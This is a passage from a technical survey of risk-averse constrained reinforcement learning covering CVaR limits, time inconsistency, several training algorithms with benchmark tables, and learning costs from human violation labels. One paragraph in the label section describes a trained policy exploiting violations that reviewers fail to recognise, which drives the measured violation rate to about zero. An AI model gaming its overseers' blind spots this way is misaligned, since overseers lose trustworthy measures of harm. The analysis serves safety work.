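Some researchers question whether subadditivity is always desirable. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) considers insurers that must hold capital equal to their measured risk. When two insurers merge, the required capital can fall so far that the risk of losses exceeding it rises. The objection is weaker for a limit on an episode's cost, because the designer can constrain the total directly and dividing the budget is conservative.

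CVaR is the least restrictive coherent risk measure for which a limit also guarantees the chance constraint. Tasche (2002), in *Expected shortfall and beyond*, describes it as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below VaR.

### Spectral risk measures and stochastic dominance

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode in the worst fraction α and none to the others. A spectral risk measure allows other weightings. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of episodes do not exceed. The measure is then

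∫ Q(q) φ(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1,

where the weight φ is never negative, never decreases as q rises, and integrates to 1. A constant weight gives the mean. A weight of 0 up to 1 − α and 1/α beyond it gives CVaR. VaR would put all its weight on a single point and none on anything worse, so it does not qualify. A designer who cares about ordinary episodes as well as bad ones could average the mean and the CVaR, which gives 8.25 for policy A and 110 for policy B.

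In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) generalise the variational formula in another way, by replacing max(C − ν, 0)/α with other functions of C − ν.

All these measures require the designer to choose a weighting. First-order stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing whole distributions. Policy A is at least as good as policy B by this criterion if, for every threshold x, A's cost is no more likely than B's to exceed x. A's risk is then no higher than B's under every spectral risk measure, whatever its weights.

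However, many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. For example, A is more likely to cost over 10, but less likely to cost over 100, than a policy that costs 1,500 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore relaxes strict dominance to a sum of gaps between the two distributions, and uses this sum to constrain language models relative to a reference policy.

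### Plans that stop looking best midway

The plan with the lowest CVaR at the start of an episode may not have the lowest CVaR halfway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example, restated here with costs instead of rewards. An episode ends without any cost with probability 90% and otherwise reaches a junction. Turning right costs 2 for certain. Turning left costs 1 with probability 90% and 4 with probability 10%.

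With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of all episodes consists of exactly those that reach the junction. Planning to turn left gives a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and planning to turn right gives 2, so left is better. But if the system recalculates at the junction with the same α, it considers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes. The CVaR is then 4 for left and 2 for right, so it turns right. This behaviour would violate a CVaR limit of 1.5 that the original plan met, because always turning right has a CVaR of 2 when measured from the start.

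This is called time inconsistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is still optimal given everything that has happened so far.

One solution is to keep judging actions by the risk of the whole episode as measured at the start, which researchers call static or precommitted CVaR. Under the variational formula, once the designer has fixed ν at its best starting value, here 0, the system only has to minimise the expected excess of total cost over ν. At the junction that excess is 1.3 for left and 2 for right, so the system keeps to its plan. However, it must track the cost it has already incurred, because the best action at a given position can depend on how much of ν remains.

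Gagne and Dayan describe this commitment as a change in α from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the junction. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a popular planning algorithm based on changing α can choose the wrong action.

Nested CVaR instead changes the objective. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it calculates

ρₜ = cₜ + CVaR(ρₜ₊₁),

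where cₜ is the cost at step t and the CVaR covers what may happen next, given the present state. In the example it favours turning right both at the start and at the junction. The best action depends only on the current state, so ordinary dynamic programming works without a record of past costs.

Nested CVaR takes the worst tenth of a worst tenth, step after step, which soon gives enormous weight to remote events. Suppose that a cost of 5 arises only if three events in a row go wrong, each with a 10% chance. Its probability is one in a thousand, and the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.05. The nested CVaR is 5, so a system that minimises it would choose a certain cost of 4 instead. Gagne and Dayan found the same behaviour in a modified version of their task.

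However, a nested CVaR limit can accept a policy that a static CVaR limit would reject. Suppose that after the first step, 5% of episodes are sure to cost 26, and each of the others will cost 26 with probability 9% and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.1, the second group has a CVaR of 23.4 from that point. The nested CVaR at the start is the average of 26 and 23.4, or 24.7, which is within a budget of 25. Yet 13.6% of episodes cost 26, so the static CVaR is 26, which exceeds the budget.

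The nested figure also depends on how finely the designer divides an episode into steps, since each additional decision makes it more conservative. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) makes this point about financial hedges that traders revise at intervals. It also proves that the mean is the only coherent spectral measure that stays time-consistent however information arrives, so no choice of weights can be both sensitive to the tail and consistent at every step.

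Static CVaR is the better fit for a limit that someone will audit. It limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to at most d, which anyone with enough episode records can check. Nested CVaR ensures that a plan chosen now will still be preferred later under the same criterion, but its value is not the average of any fixed share of episodes. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, also consider static measures easy to interpret and nested ones hard to interpret. They add that a static measure needs a fixed end point, which a system that operates indefinitely does not have.

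Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the costs of single steps, pooled across all episodes. This controls how severe the worst steps are but doesn't account for how they cluster within episodes. If every episode has 1,000 steps, a policy with 100 steps that each cost one point in a tenth of its episodes gets the same CVaR as a policy with ten such steps in every episode.

### Harms that CVaR treats alike

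CVaR averages costs within the tail, so, like the mean, it can give rare severe costs the same value as more frequent, milder ones. At α = 0.1, the policy that costs 1,500 once in 1,000 episodes has a CVaR of 15, the same as policy A. In general, if costs are never negative and at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes cost nothing, CVaR equals the mean divided by α. For such policies, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 is the same as an expected-cost limit of 2.5. Reducing α to 0.001 gives policy A a CVaR of 30 and the other policy a CVaR of 1,500, but then only 100 of 100,000 recorded episodes are in the tail.

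CVaR also requires the numbers to measure harm on a meaningful scale. A chance constraint requires only a judgement about which episodes are over the budget, whereas CVaR requires a judgement about how many times worse one accident is than another. Suppose a policy has an accident scored at 400 points in 0.5% of episodes. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20, which is worse than policy A's 15. If the designer scores the accident at 200 points instead, the CVaR drops to 10 and the ranking reverses, although neither policy's violation probability changes.

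For some heavy-tailed losses, CVaR is infinite. If the probability of a cost above x is 1/xᵏ for every x above 1, CVaR is twice the VaR when k is 2 and 11 times the VaR when k is 1.1. When k is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite at every α, even though VaR is finite. An estimate from a finite number of episodes would still be finite, but it would tend to keep growing as more data came in. This problem does not arise in simulated tasks, where an episode of 1,000 steps at one point each cannot cost more than 1,000. Capping the cost of real accidents would also keep CVaR finite, but it would treat all accidents beyond the cap as equally bad.

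## Training a policy under a tail limit

The multiplier loop for a limit on expected cost needs only the average cost of a batch of episodes. A CVaR limit also requires finding the cost at which the worst tail begins and training the policy to avoid the episodes in that tail. Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and colleagues set out the basic method in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2017).

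### The basic loop

The method puts the variational formula for CVaR into the multiplier objective:

E[R] − λ(ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α − d).

Training adjusts the policy and ν to raise this expression, and adjusts λ to lower it. Each round has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the total reward and total cost of each.
2. Update ν, the running estimate of the VaR. Raise it if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost more than ν, and lower it if fewer do.
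3. Update the policy. An ordinary policy gradient weights the actions in each episode by its reward R. Here the weight is R − λ max(C − ν, 0)/α, so only episodes that cost more than ν incur a penalty.
4. Update λ as in the loop for expected cost, but compare the budget with the formula's estimate of CVaR instead of the mean cost.

Suppose that α = 0.1, d = 25, ν = 20 and λ = 0.5, and that 150 of 1,000 episodes have a cost of 60 each while the rest have costs below 20. Since 15% of episodes exceed ν, more than α = 10%, step 2 would raise ν. With ν still at 20, step 3 would subtract 0.5 × 40/0.1 = 200 from the weight of each of the 150 episodes and nothing from the others. The formula in step 4 would give 20 + 0.15 × 40/0.1 = 80, which is over the budget of 25, so λ would rise.

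The true CVaR in this example is 60, and the estimate is too high because ν is too low. CVaR is the minimum of the formula over all values of ν, so a policy that meets the limit at the wrong ν also meets it at the right one. Lee and colleagues take this argument from Chow and colleagues and use it to justify optimising ν together with the policy. The argument holds only for exact averages, so a small batch of episodes can still give a CVaR estimate that is too low.

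### Why the policy may need a running total

The best action can depend on the cost already incurred. With ν = 20, a step that costs 10 adds nothing to the penalty if the robot has accumulated 5 points, but adds 10 points of excess if it has accumulated 20. A policy that observes only the robot's position has to treat the two cases alike.

Adding the running total y to the state removes this problem. It also lets the algorithm assign the penalty step by step. When a step with cost c raises the total from y to y + c, the excess grows by

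max(y + c − ν, 0) − max(y − ν, 0).

If ν is not negative, these amounts add up to max(C − ν, 0) over the episode. A learned estimate of future cost can then use each step without waiting for the final total.

### Why smaller tails give noisier gradients

Out of 1,000 episodes, about 100 fall in the tail when α = 0.1, but only about one does when α = 0.001. Dividing by α in the policy update keeps the average size of the gradient correct, but it gives very large weights to the few episodes that contribute.

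Tangri and Calliess proved that, for a CVaR limit, the variance of the estimated gradient is at least (1 − α)/(αN) times the squared length of the true gradient, assuming that exactly a fraction α of episodes exceed ν. With N = 1,000 episodes, the typical error is therefore at least 9% of the true gradient's length at α = 0.1, 22% at α = 0.02 and about 100% at α = 0.001. If α is reduced tenfold, keeping the noise the same takes roughly ten times as many episodes.

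The violation indicator wastes even more data, because its signal comes only from violations, which become rarer as the policy improves. A policy with a violation rate of 0.2% produces about two informative episodes in a thousand, even if the designer tolerates 2%.

### Critics that predict the whole distribution

A cost critic is a learned estimate of the total future cost that follows an action. It learns from individual steps by comparing its prediction at one step with the observed cost plus its prediction at the next. Many algorithms store past steps and reuse them, so a rare accident can contribute to many updates. A distributional critic predicts the tail of the future cost as well as the mean, which is all an ordinary critic predicts.

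Yang, Simão and colleagues used such a critic in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC (2021). It extends soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored steps and rewards some randomness in the policy. WCSAC replaces the expected future cost in the multiplier objective with the CVaR of the future cost.

The 2021 version assumes that future cost has a Gaussian distribution. The critic estimates its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is then about μ + 1.75σ. This estimate can be badly wrong for rare accidents. If a policy has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and zero otherwise, μ is 10 and σ is 30, which gives a CVaR of about 63 instead of 100. In two simulated tasks, Tangri and Calliess found that assuming Gaussian tails would have understated the violation rates of their trained policies by factors of about 30,000 and two million.

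A 2023 version of WCSAC drops the Gaussian assumption and uses an implicit quantile network. The network takes a fraction q as an extra input and predicts the cost that a fraction q of outcomes do not exceed. For q = 0.9, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction rises until about a tenth of outcomes lie above it. Averaging the predictions for q between 1 − α and 1 gives the CVaR.

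WCSAC updates its multiplier from the cost critic's estimate of the tail, so the multiplier stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) instead update the multiplier from the CVaR of recently completed episodes, though the cost critic still guides the policy. They also train six reward critics with added random noise to keep their errors from becoming too similar. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so they trained it with a standard optimiser.

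Keswani and colleagues proved that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most its root-mean-square quantile error divided by √α. A quantile error of 2 points could produce a CVaR error of up to 6.3 points at α = 0.1 and 20 points at α = 0.01. A designer could subtract this margin from the budget, but calculating it requires the true quantile error, which is unknown. Keswani and colleagues used the full budget and argued that the error was small because the critic's training loss became small. A small loss is weak evidence of this, since the loss mostly measures whether the critic's predictions agree with one another from step to step.

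On ten simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25, they compared the method with WCSAC and four algorithms that limit expected cost. The new method's mean cost was within budget on all ten tasks and the lowest on seven, including one tie with WCSAC. Among methods with a mean cost within budget, it had the highest reward on four tasks, all of which limited a robot's speed. No method met the budget of 0.1 on a driving simulator, but the new one had the lowest mean cost.

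These results are little evidence about rare accidents, because α was 0.5 and the main comparison reports only mean costs. Since costs are never negative, the CVaR, which here is the average of the worst half, is at most twice the mean. It was therefore within budget on the seven tasks where the mean was below 12.5. On the other three, the reported means do not show whether the policy met its CVaR limit.

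### Discounted predictions and whole-episode budgets

The critic in Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic discounts future costs by 1% per step, whereas the multiplier is updated from undiscounted episode totals. Suppose a policy incurs 100 points of cost, spread evenly over 1,000 steps. The discounted total at the start is about 10. If the multiplier were updated by comparing this total with a budget of 25, it would fall, even though the episode's undiscounted cost is four times the budget.

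Using complete episodes to update the multiplier avoids this error, but the policy update still relies on discounted predictions. A cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Raising λ scales all costs by the same factor, so it can't correct the balance between early and late costs. Converting the budget to a discounted figure works only if the designer knows when costs will occur. For example, if costs are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes about 2.5.

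WCSAC and its successor also apply the same α to the future cost from every stored state, without keeping a running total of the cost so far. At the junction in the previous section's example, this favours turning right, even though turning left gives a lower CVaR for the whole episode. The costs of complete episodes therefore still need to be measured, even when the predicted CVaR is low at each step.

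### Using the mean and variance instead

Canary, the algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trains the policy under the Cantelli limit from the previous section instead of estimating the tail directly. In that limit, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an episode's cost.

Let g = d − μ be the gap between the budget and the mean, and assume it is positive. For any u ≥ 0, the ratio (C − μ + u)²/(g + u)² is at least 1 whenever C reaches d, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability that C reaches d:

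P(C ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(g + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/g, where it equals σ²/(σ² + g²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

With δ = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the mean cost must be seven standard deviations below the budget. If the cost were Gaussian, about two would be enough. Without such an assumption about the distribution, no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

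To train on this limit, Canary needs the variance as a sum over steps. If y is the running total before a step with cost c, that step adds c² + 2yc to the square of the total. For two steps that cost 1 and 2, the additions are 1 and 8, which sum to 9, the square of the total cost of 3. A critic can learn to predict these additions once the state includes y.

Canary then follows constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which looks for the best small change to the policy that a local approximation predicts will meet the limit. If no such change exists, Canary first brings the mean within budget and then reduces the violation of the Cantelli limit. Tangri and Calliess bound how far one update can overshoot, but their bound grows to infinity as the discount factor approaches 1, and their experiments used no discounting. The bound also leaves out errors in the estimated costs.

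Estimating the mean and variance can draw on more episodes than estimating CVaR. If a fraction f of N episodes have any cost, about fN of them help to estimate the mean and variance, compared with αN for CVaR. When the cost is a robot's energy use, every episode has some cost, so f is 1 however small α becomes. When most episodes have no cost, the advantage over CVaR can disappear.

The analysis also assumes that the costs are not too heavy-tailed. Suppose almost every episode costs 1 point and one in 10,000 costs 1,000. A batch of 1,000 episodes usually contains no 1,000-point episode, so its estimated variance is close to zero. Canary would then fail to detect the risk, as would a CVaR estimate.

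Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with δ = 0.02 on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward with limited energy. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The baselines were CPO with the violation indicator and two methods with CVaR limits: CPPO, which uses a multiplier, and CVaR-CPO, which uses CPO's updates with a distributional critic. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

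| Method | EcoAnt violations | EcoAnt reward | PointGoal violations | PointGoal reward | IcyLake violations | IcyLake reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO with indicator | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |

Canary kept its violation rate at or below 2% in every EcoAnt run and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO did so in 87% of PointGoal runs, with higher reward than Canary, but in only 53% of IcyLake runs and no EcoAnt runs. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain CPPO's failure on IcyLake, since all 12 settings the researchers tried gave violation rates between 32% and 37%.

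Canary was safer than unconstrained PPO but earned much less reward. PPO earned 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal, although it broke the budget in more than half of episodes on both. Canary also failed to meet its Cantelli limit in every run on these two tasks. Its violation rates were still low, partly because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative that a policy can miss the stricter limit and still meet the chance constraint.

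### Limits on single steps

The step-level limits of Lee and colleagues simplify training. The penalty at each step depends only on that step's cost, so the policy needs no running total. Their framework covers optimised certainty equivalents, which generalise CVaR.

For fixed values of ν and λ, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward. The method trains a policy on that reward with a standard algorithm, runs it to collect data, and then takes small steps in ν and λ. It repeats this until ν and λ converge. Each change in ν or λ requires training a new, nearly optimal policy, which takes a lot of computation.

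The theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies for each fixed ν, so the multiplier approach gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem when ν is fixed. To extend this to the full problem, Lee and colleagues assume that for every ν in some range around the best value, at least one policy meets the limits with room to spare. They also prove that the loop approaches a stationary point, where small changes to ν bring little improvement, if the objective is smooth enough and the trained policies are nearly optimal. This point may not be the best solution, and convergence may be slow. Halving the permitted distance from a stationary point can multiply their bound on the number of rounds by 256.

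They tested the method on robots with random noise in their actions. In tasks with a speed limit, ν settled at the speed that the robot exceeded in a fraction α of steps, as the theory predicts. In four navigation tasks, they compared the method's cost and reward with those of unconstrained PPO, averaged over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, step limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, step limit |
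|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method clearly reduced cost, but it also reduced reward on Button by almost 90%. Ten clean episodes are too few to establish a low violation rate, because a policy that incurred some cost in 20% of episodes would produce ten clean ones about 11% of the time. The table also has no baseline that limits expected cost, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from targeting the tail.

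### Exploring when caution gets in the way

Risk-averse training can also fail because the policy never discovers a safe way to do its task. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a small maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens with probability 15% or 10%, depending on the version. The short route's mean cost of 4.7 or 3.8 is within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route satisfies the CVaR limit.

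Soft actor-critic with an expected-cost limit took the short route in all ten training runs of each version. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs when the guard's probability was 15%, and in three when it was 10%. It could get stuck in a policy that took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long route.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) trains several cost critics from different starting weights. Disagreement among the critics indicates that the cost is uncertain. While collecting data, ORAC uses deliberately low estimates of the cost's CVaR and high estimates of reward, and shifts its actions towards those that look best under both. The size of the shift is limited and falls to zero over training. The policy still learns through WCSAC's ordinary updates, so the optimism affects only which experience ORAC collects.

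In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs at the higher guard probability and in eight at the lower one. The researchers had to place a small bonus along that route to encourage exploration, so ORAC did not entirely solve the problem. Training also involves some danger because ORAC tries actions whose cost is uncertain. It is designed to produce a policy that is safe at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

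McCarthy and colleagues measured the tail directly on two robot tasks with a budget of 10, running 100 test episodes for each of ten trained policies. The table shows the results at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25. "CVaR" is the average cost over the fraction of episodes that the method was trained to limit.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 CVaR | PointButton1 reward | PointButton1 CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
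| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Most differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small compared with the variation between runs. Both had much lower tail costs than soft actor-critic with an expected-cost limit, whose CVaR at α = 0.5 was 25.4 on PointGoal1 and 29.4 on PointButton1. But that baseline also exceeded its own limit, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7, so part of the gap is due to poor enforcement rather than to limiting the mean.

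In the last test, a building had to keep a comfortable temperature through random power cuts, with a budget of 720 and α = 0.05. WCSAC and ORAC both met the limit, with CVaRs of 700 and 703, compared with 861 for the expected-cost baseline. The reward, which measured how little demand the building placed on the grid, was −1,418 for WCSAC, −1,299 for ORAC and −606 for the baseline. ORAC's better exploration therefore recovered only about a seventh of the reward that WCSAC lost to risk aversion.

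## Learning the cost from human violation labels

In the previous section's experiments, a simulator provided the cost of each step. Where no such measurement exists, people can label recorded behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and a cost model can learn from their labels.

The simplest such model estimates the probability p that a case is a violation. Training minimises a loss of −ln p for each case that reviewers flagged and −ln(1 − p) for each case that they passed. If reviewers flag 30 out of 100 cases that the model cannot tell apart, the total loss is smallest at p = 0.3. With enough data, the model learns how often reviewers would flag a case, and the average of p over a policy's episodes estimates how often they would flag that policy's episodes. This can differ from the policy's violation rate if reviewers make mistakes.

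### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Suppose 1% of episodes are violations, and reviewers catch 80% of violations but also wrongly flag 2% of safe episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, they flag 80 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. The observed violation rate is 2.78%, and only 29% of the flags are correct.

Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of violations that reviewers catch, and f the share of safe cases that they wrongly flag. The observed rate is then q = sv + f(1 − v). Solving for v gives

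v = (q − f)/(s − f),

which in the example is 0.0078/0.78, or 1%. Without the correction, even a perfectly safe policy would appear to have a violation rate of 2%, so a chance constraint with δ = 0.01 would reject every policy. The same correction works in training. If the loss compares the labels with f + (s − f)p instead of p, the best-fitting p is the true probability of a violation, provided that s and f are the same for every kind of case.

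Even when the designer knows s and f exactly, estimating v to a given precision takes about 4.5 times as many labels as it would with perfect reviewers.

The estimate is more sensitive to f than to s. If s is 70% or 90%, the estimate changes only to 1.15% or 0.89%. But if f is 1.5%, the estimate rises to 1.63%, and if f is 2.5%, it falls to 0.36%. At 3% it is negative, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates must be wrong. To measure f, the designer needs cases already known to be safe. A test on 1,000 of them would typically give a 95% range for f of about 1.1% to 2.9%, so the true violation rate could be anything from zero to 2.1%. More ordinary labels would not narrow this range, because they only make q more precise. Knowing f to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 75,000 known-safe cases. Without them, a cautious designer would use the top of the range for the violation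 rate, 2.1%, as the next section explains.

Using several reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three would catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag only 0.12% of safe cases, so 88% of flags would be right. But suppose a fifth of violations are of a kind that no reviewer recognises, and reviewers catch all the others. Each reviewer still catches 80%, and so does the majority, however many reviewers vote, because they all miss the same violations. An audit by people who also fail to recognise that kind would put s at 100%.

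Training can increase the number of violations that reviewers miss. The cost model learns to treat these violations as harmless, so the policy may commit more of them if they increase reward. Suppose the trained policy commits no recognisable violations but commits an unrecognised one in 5% of episodes. Reviewers then flag about 2% of episodes, all wrongly, and the formula gives a violation rate of about zero. The formula fails because the value of s held only for the old mix of violations. Detecting the error requires evidence independent of the reviewers' judgement, such as accident reports or physical measurements.

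### RLSF: copying the label to every step

The training methods described earlier need a cost for each step, but a label on a whole episode doesn't identify the step that caused the violation. Working out which steps were responsible is called credit assignment. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) for this problem. The method assumes that each step is inherently safe or unsafe, with a cost of 0 or 1, and that the designer knows the budget. An evaluator divides an episode into segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

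If the model gives each step a probability of being safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these. For long segments this product approaches zero, which makes training unstable. For example, a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of 0.00004. RLSF avoids the product by copying the segment's label to every step in it and training an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best estimate for a step is then the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below half.

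With correct labels, an unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so it always gets a cost of 1. A safe step also gets a cost of 1 if it appears mostly in unsafe segments. For example, if every episode starts in the same corridor and 60% of episodes later end in a crash, the corridor gets a cost of 1. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, so a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. Chirra and colleagues prove this for data that cover every state. Because of the majority rule, RLSF can tolerate scattered mistakes by the evaluator, but not a kind of violation that the evaluator consistently misses.

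The overestimate is sure to disappear only when each segment is a single step. Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments in their driving tasks and in the tasks with small obstacles, so their results on the hardest tasks relied on a label for every step. A script generated all the feedback using the true cost. In one test, they trained a four-legged robot with a cost model learned from a different, simpler robot. The four-legged robot reached its goals with a mean cost of 37.3, within the budget of 40, compared with 40.9 when trained on the true cost.

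### TraCeS: the probability of no violation so far

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), presented at ICML, does not require a known budget and lets a step's cost depend on what came before it. Reviewers look at an episode up to a checkpoint and say whether a violation has occurred yet.

Let pₜ be the estimated probability that no violation has occurred by the end of step t, given everything the system has done up to then. For an episode of n steps,

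pₙ = p₁ × (p₂/p₁) × (p₃/p₂) × … × (pₙ/pₙ₋₁),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. Each ratio shows how much one more step reduces the chance that the episode is still acceptable. TraCeS defines the cost of step t as

cₜ = −ln(pₜ/pₜ₋₁), with p₀ = 1.

The costs add up to −ln pₙ. If the estimates after three steps are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.49, the costs are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.69, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total. A recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a summary of them, outputs the ratios, which are always between 0 and 1. Training fits pₜ to the checkpoint labels with the loss given at the start of this section. The policy also receives the summary, for the same reason that a policy under a CVaR limit may need a running total.

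Suppose the designer wants at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, which is a chance constraint with δ = 0.1. If the estimates are accurate for the current policy, this means E[pₙ] ≥ 0.9. The left-hand side is an average of products, whereas the multiplier loop needs an average of sums. Jensen's inequality supplies one, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

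E[ln pₙ] ≤ ln E[pₙ].

It is therefore enough to require E[ln pₙ] ≥ ln 0.9, which is the same as

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

This is an ordinary limit on expected cost with a budget of 0.105.

The two requirements coincide if pₙ is 0.9 in every episode, but the second can be much stricter. Suppose every pₙ is close to 0 or 1, with pₙ = 1 for acceptable episodes and a single step of cost 7, the maximum Low and colleagues allow, in each violation. The limit then permits violations in only 0.105/7 = 1.5% of episodes instead of 10%. Low and colleagues expect the gap to shrink during training as the estimates become less variable. It does shrink if violations become rare, but at any given violation rate, it widens as the estimates move closer to 0 or 1.

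### Twelve tasks with a hidden budget

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. A robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit in four of them, circle an area without crossing a boundary in another four, and run down an avenue between two boundaries in the rest. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1 and the budget was 25, but TraCeS was not given either figure. A script labelled selected episodes every 20 steps, or every five in the avenue tasks. The target was for 90% of episodes to be acceptable. The table shows the mean true cost in evaluation and the average number of labelled episodes over eight training runs. The last column is for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and access to the true cost. RLSF's code did not support the avenue tasks.

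| Task | TraCeS cost | TraCeS episodes labelled | RLSF cost | RLSF episodes labelled | Cost with true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 16.2 | 5,830 | 1.6 | 3,244 | 21.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 19.8 | 5,465 | 2.6 | 3,422 | 29.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 | 4,005 | 33.8 | 7,479 | 23.5 |
| CarCircle2 | 11.9 | 4,341 | 20.2 | 7,601 | 28.3 |
| Ant | 19.5 | 4,657 | 5.8 | 9,036 | 14.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 2,749 | 0.5 | 4,349 | 2.1 |
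| Hopper | 17.1 | 2,993 | 20.4 | 6,690 | 29.1 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 5,735 | 0.3 | 15,227 | 10.3 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 6,521 | – | – | 25.4 |
| BallRun | 24.7 | 2,627 | – | – | 17.8 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 8,832 | – | – | 22.0 |
| DroneRun | 13.6 | 3,494 | – | – | 33.2 |

TraCeS kept its mean cost below 25 on every task. RLSF, which was given the budget, did so on seven of eight. Its very low costs on several tasks are consistent with its tendency to overestimate cost. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks. But on Walker2d, RLSF had a lower cost and more reward, though it used almost three times as many labelled episodes. A simpler method that, like TraCeS, was given neither the cost nor the budget exceeded 25 on seven of the 12 tasks.

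These figures are means, so they do not show whether TraCeS met its target of keeping 90% of episodes within 25. The label counts also exclude the recorded data that Low and colleagues used to pretrain the estimator. Without pretraining, mean costs were still between 17.7 and 23.5 on the four tasks they tried.

Each labelled episode of 1,000 steps came with 50 checkpoint labels. A person could supply the same information by naming the 20-step window when the violation happened, but that still requires more attention than judging the episode as a whole. Learning from long episodes with no intermediate labels is evidently still hard. With 5,000 episodes, each labelled only at the end, mean cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

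To test robustness to noise, Low and colleagues flipped labels at random, with 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The table shows the mean cost.

| Task | No noise | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The TraCeS paper describes its method as robust to moderate noise, but Hopper exceeded the budget with only 5% of labels flipped. Reward on AntRun fell from 494 without noise to 364 at 10% and 310 at 20%. One possible reason is that an estimator that fitted labels with 10% flipped would put pₙ at 0.9 even for a perfectly safe episode, which uses up the entire budget of 0.105. With 20% flipped, no policy could meet the limit. Random flips are also a fairly easy kind of noise, because a wrong label mid-episode conflicts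 with the labels around it, but a reviewer who overlooks a violation would probably mislabel every later checkpoint too.

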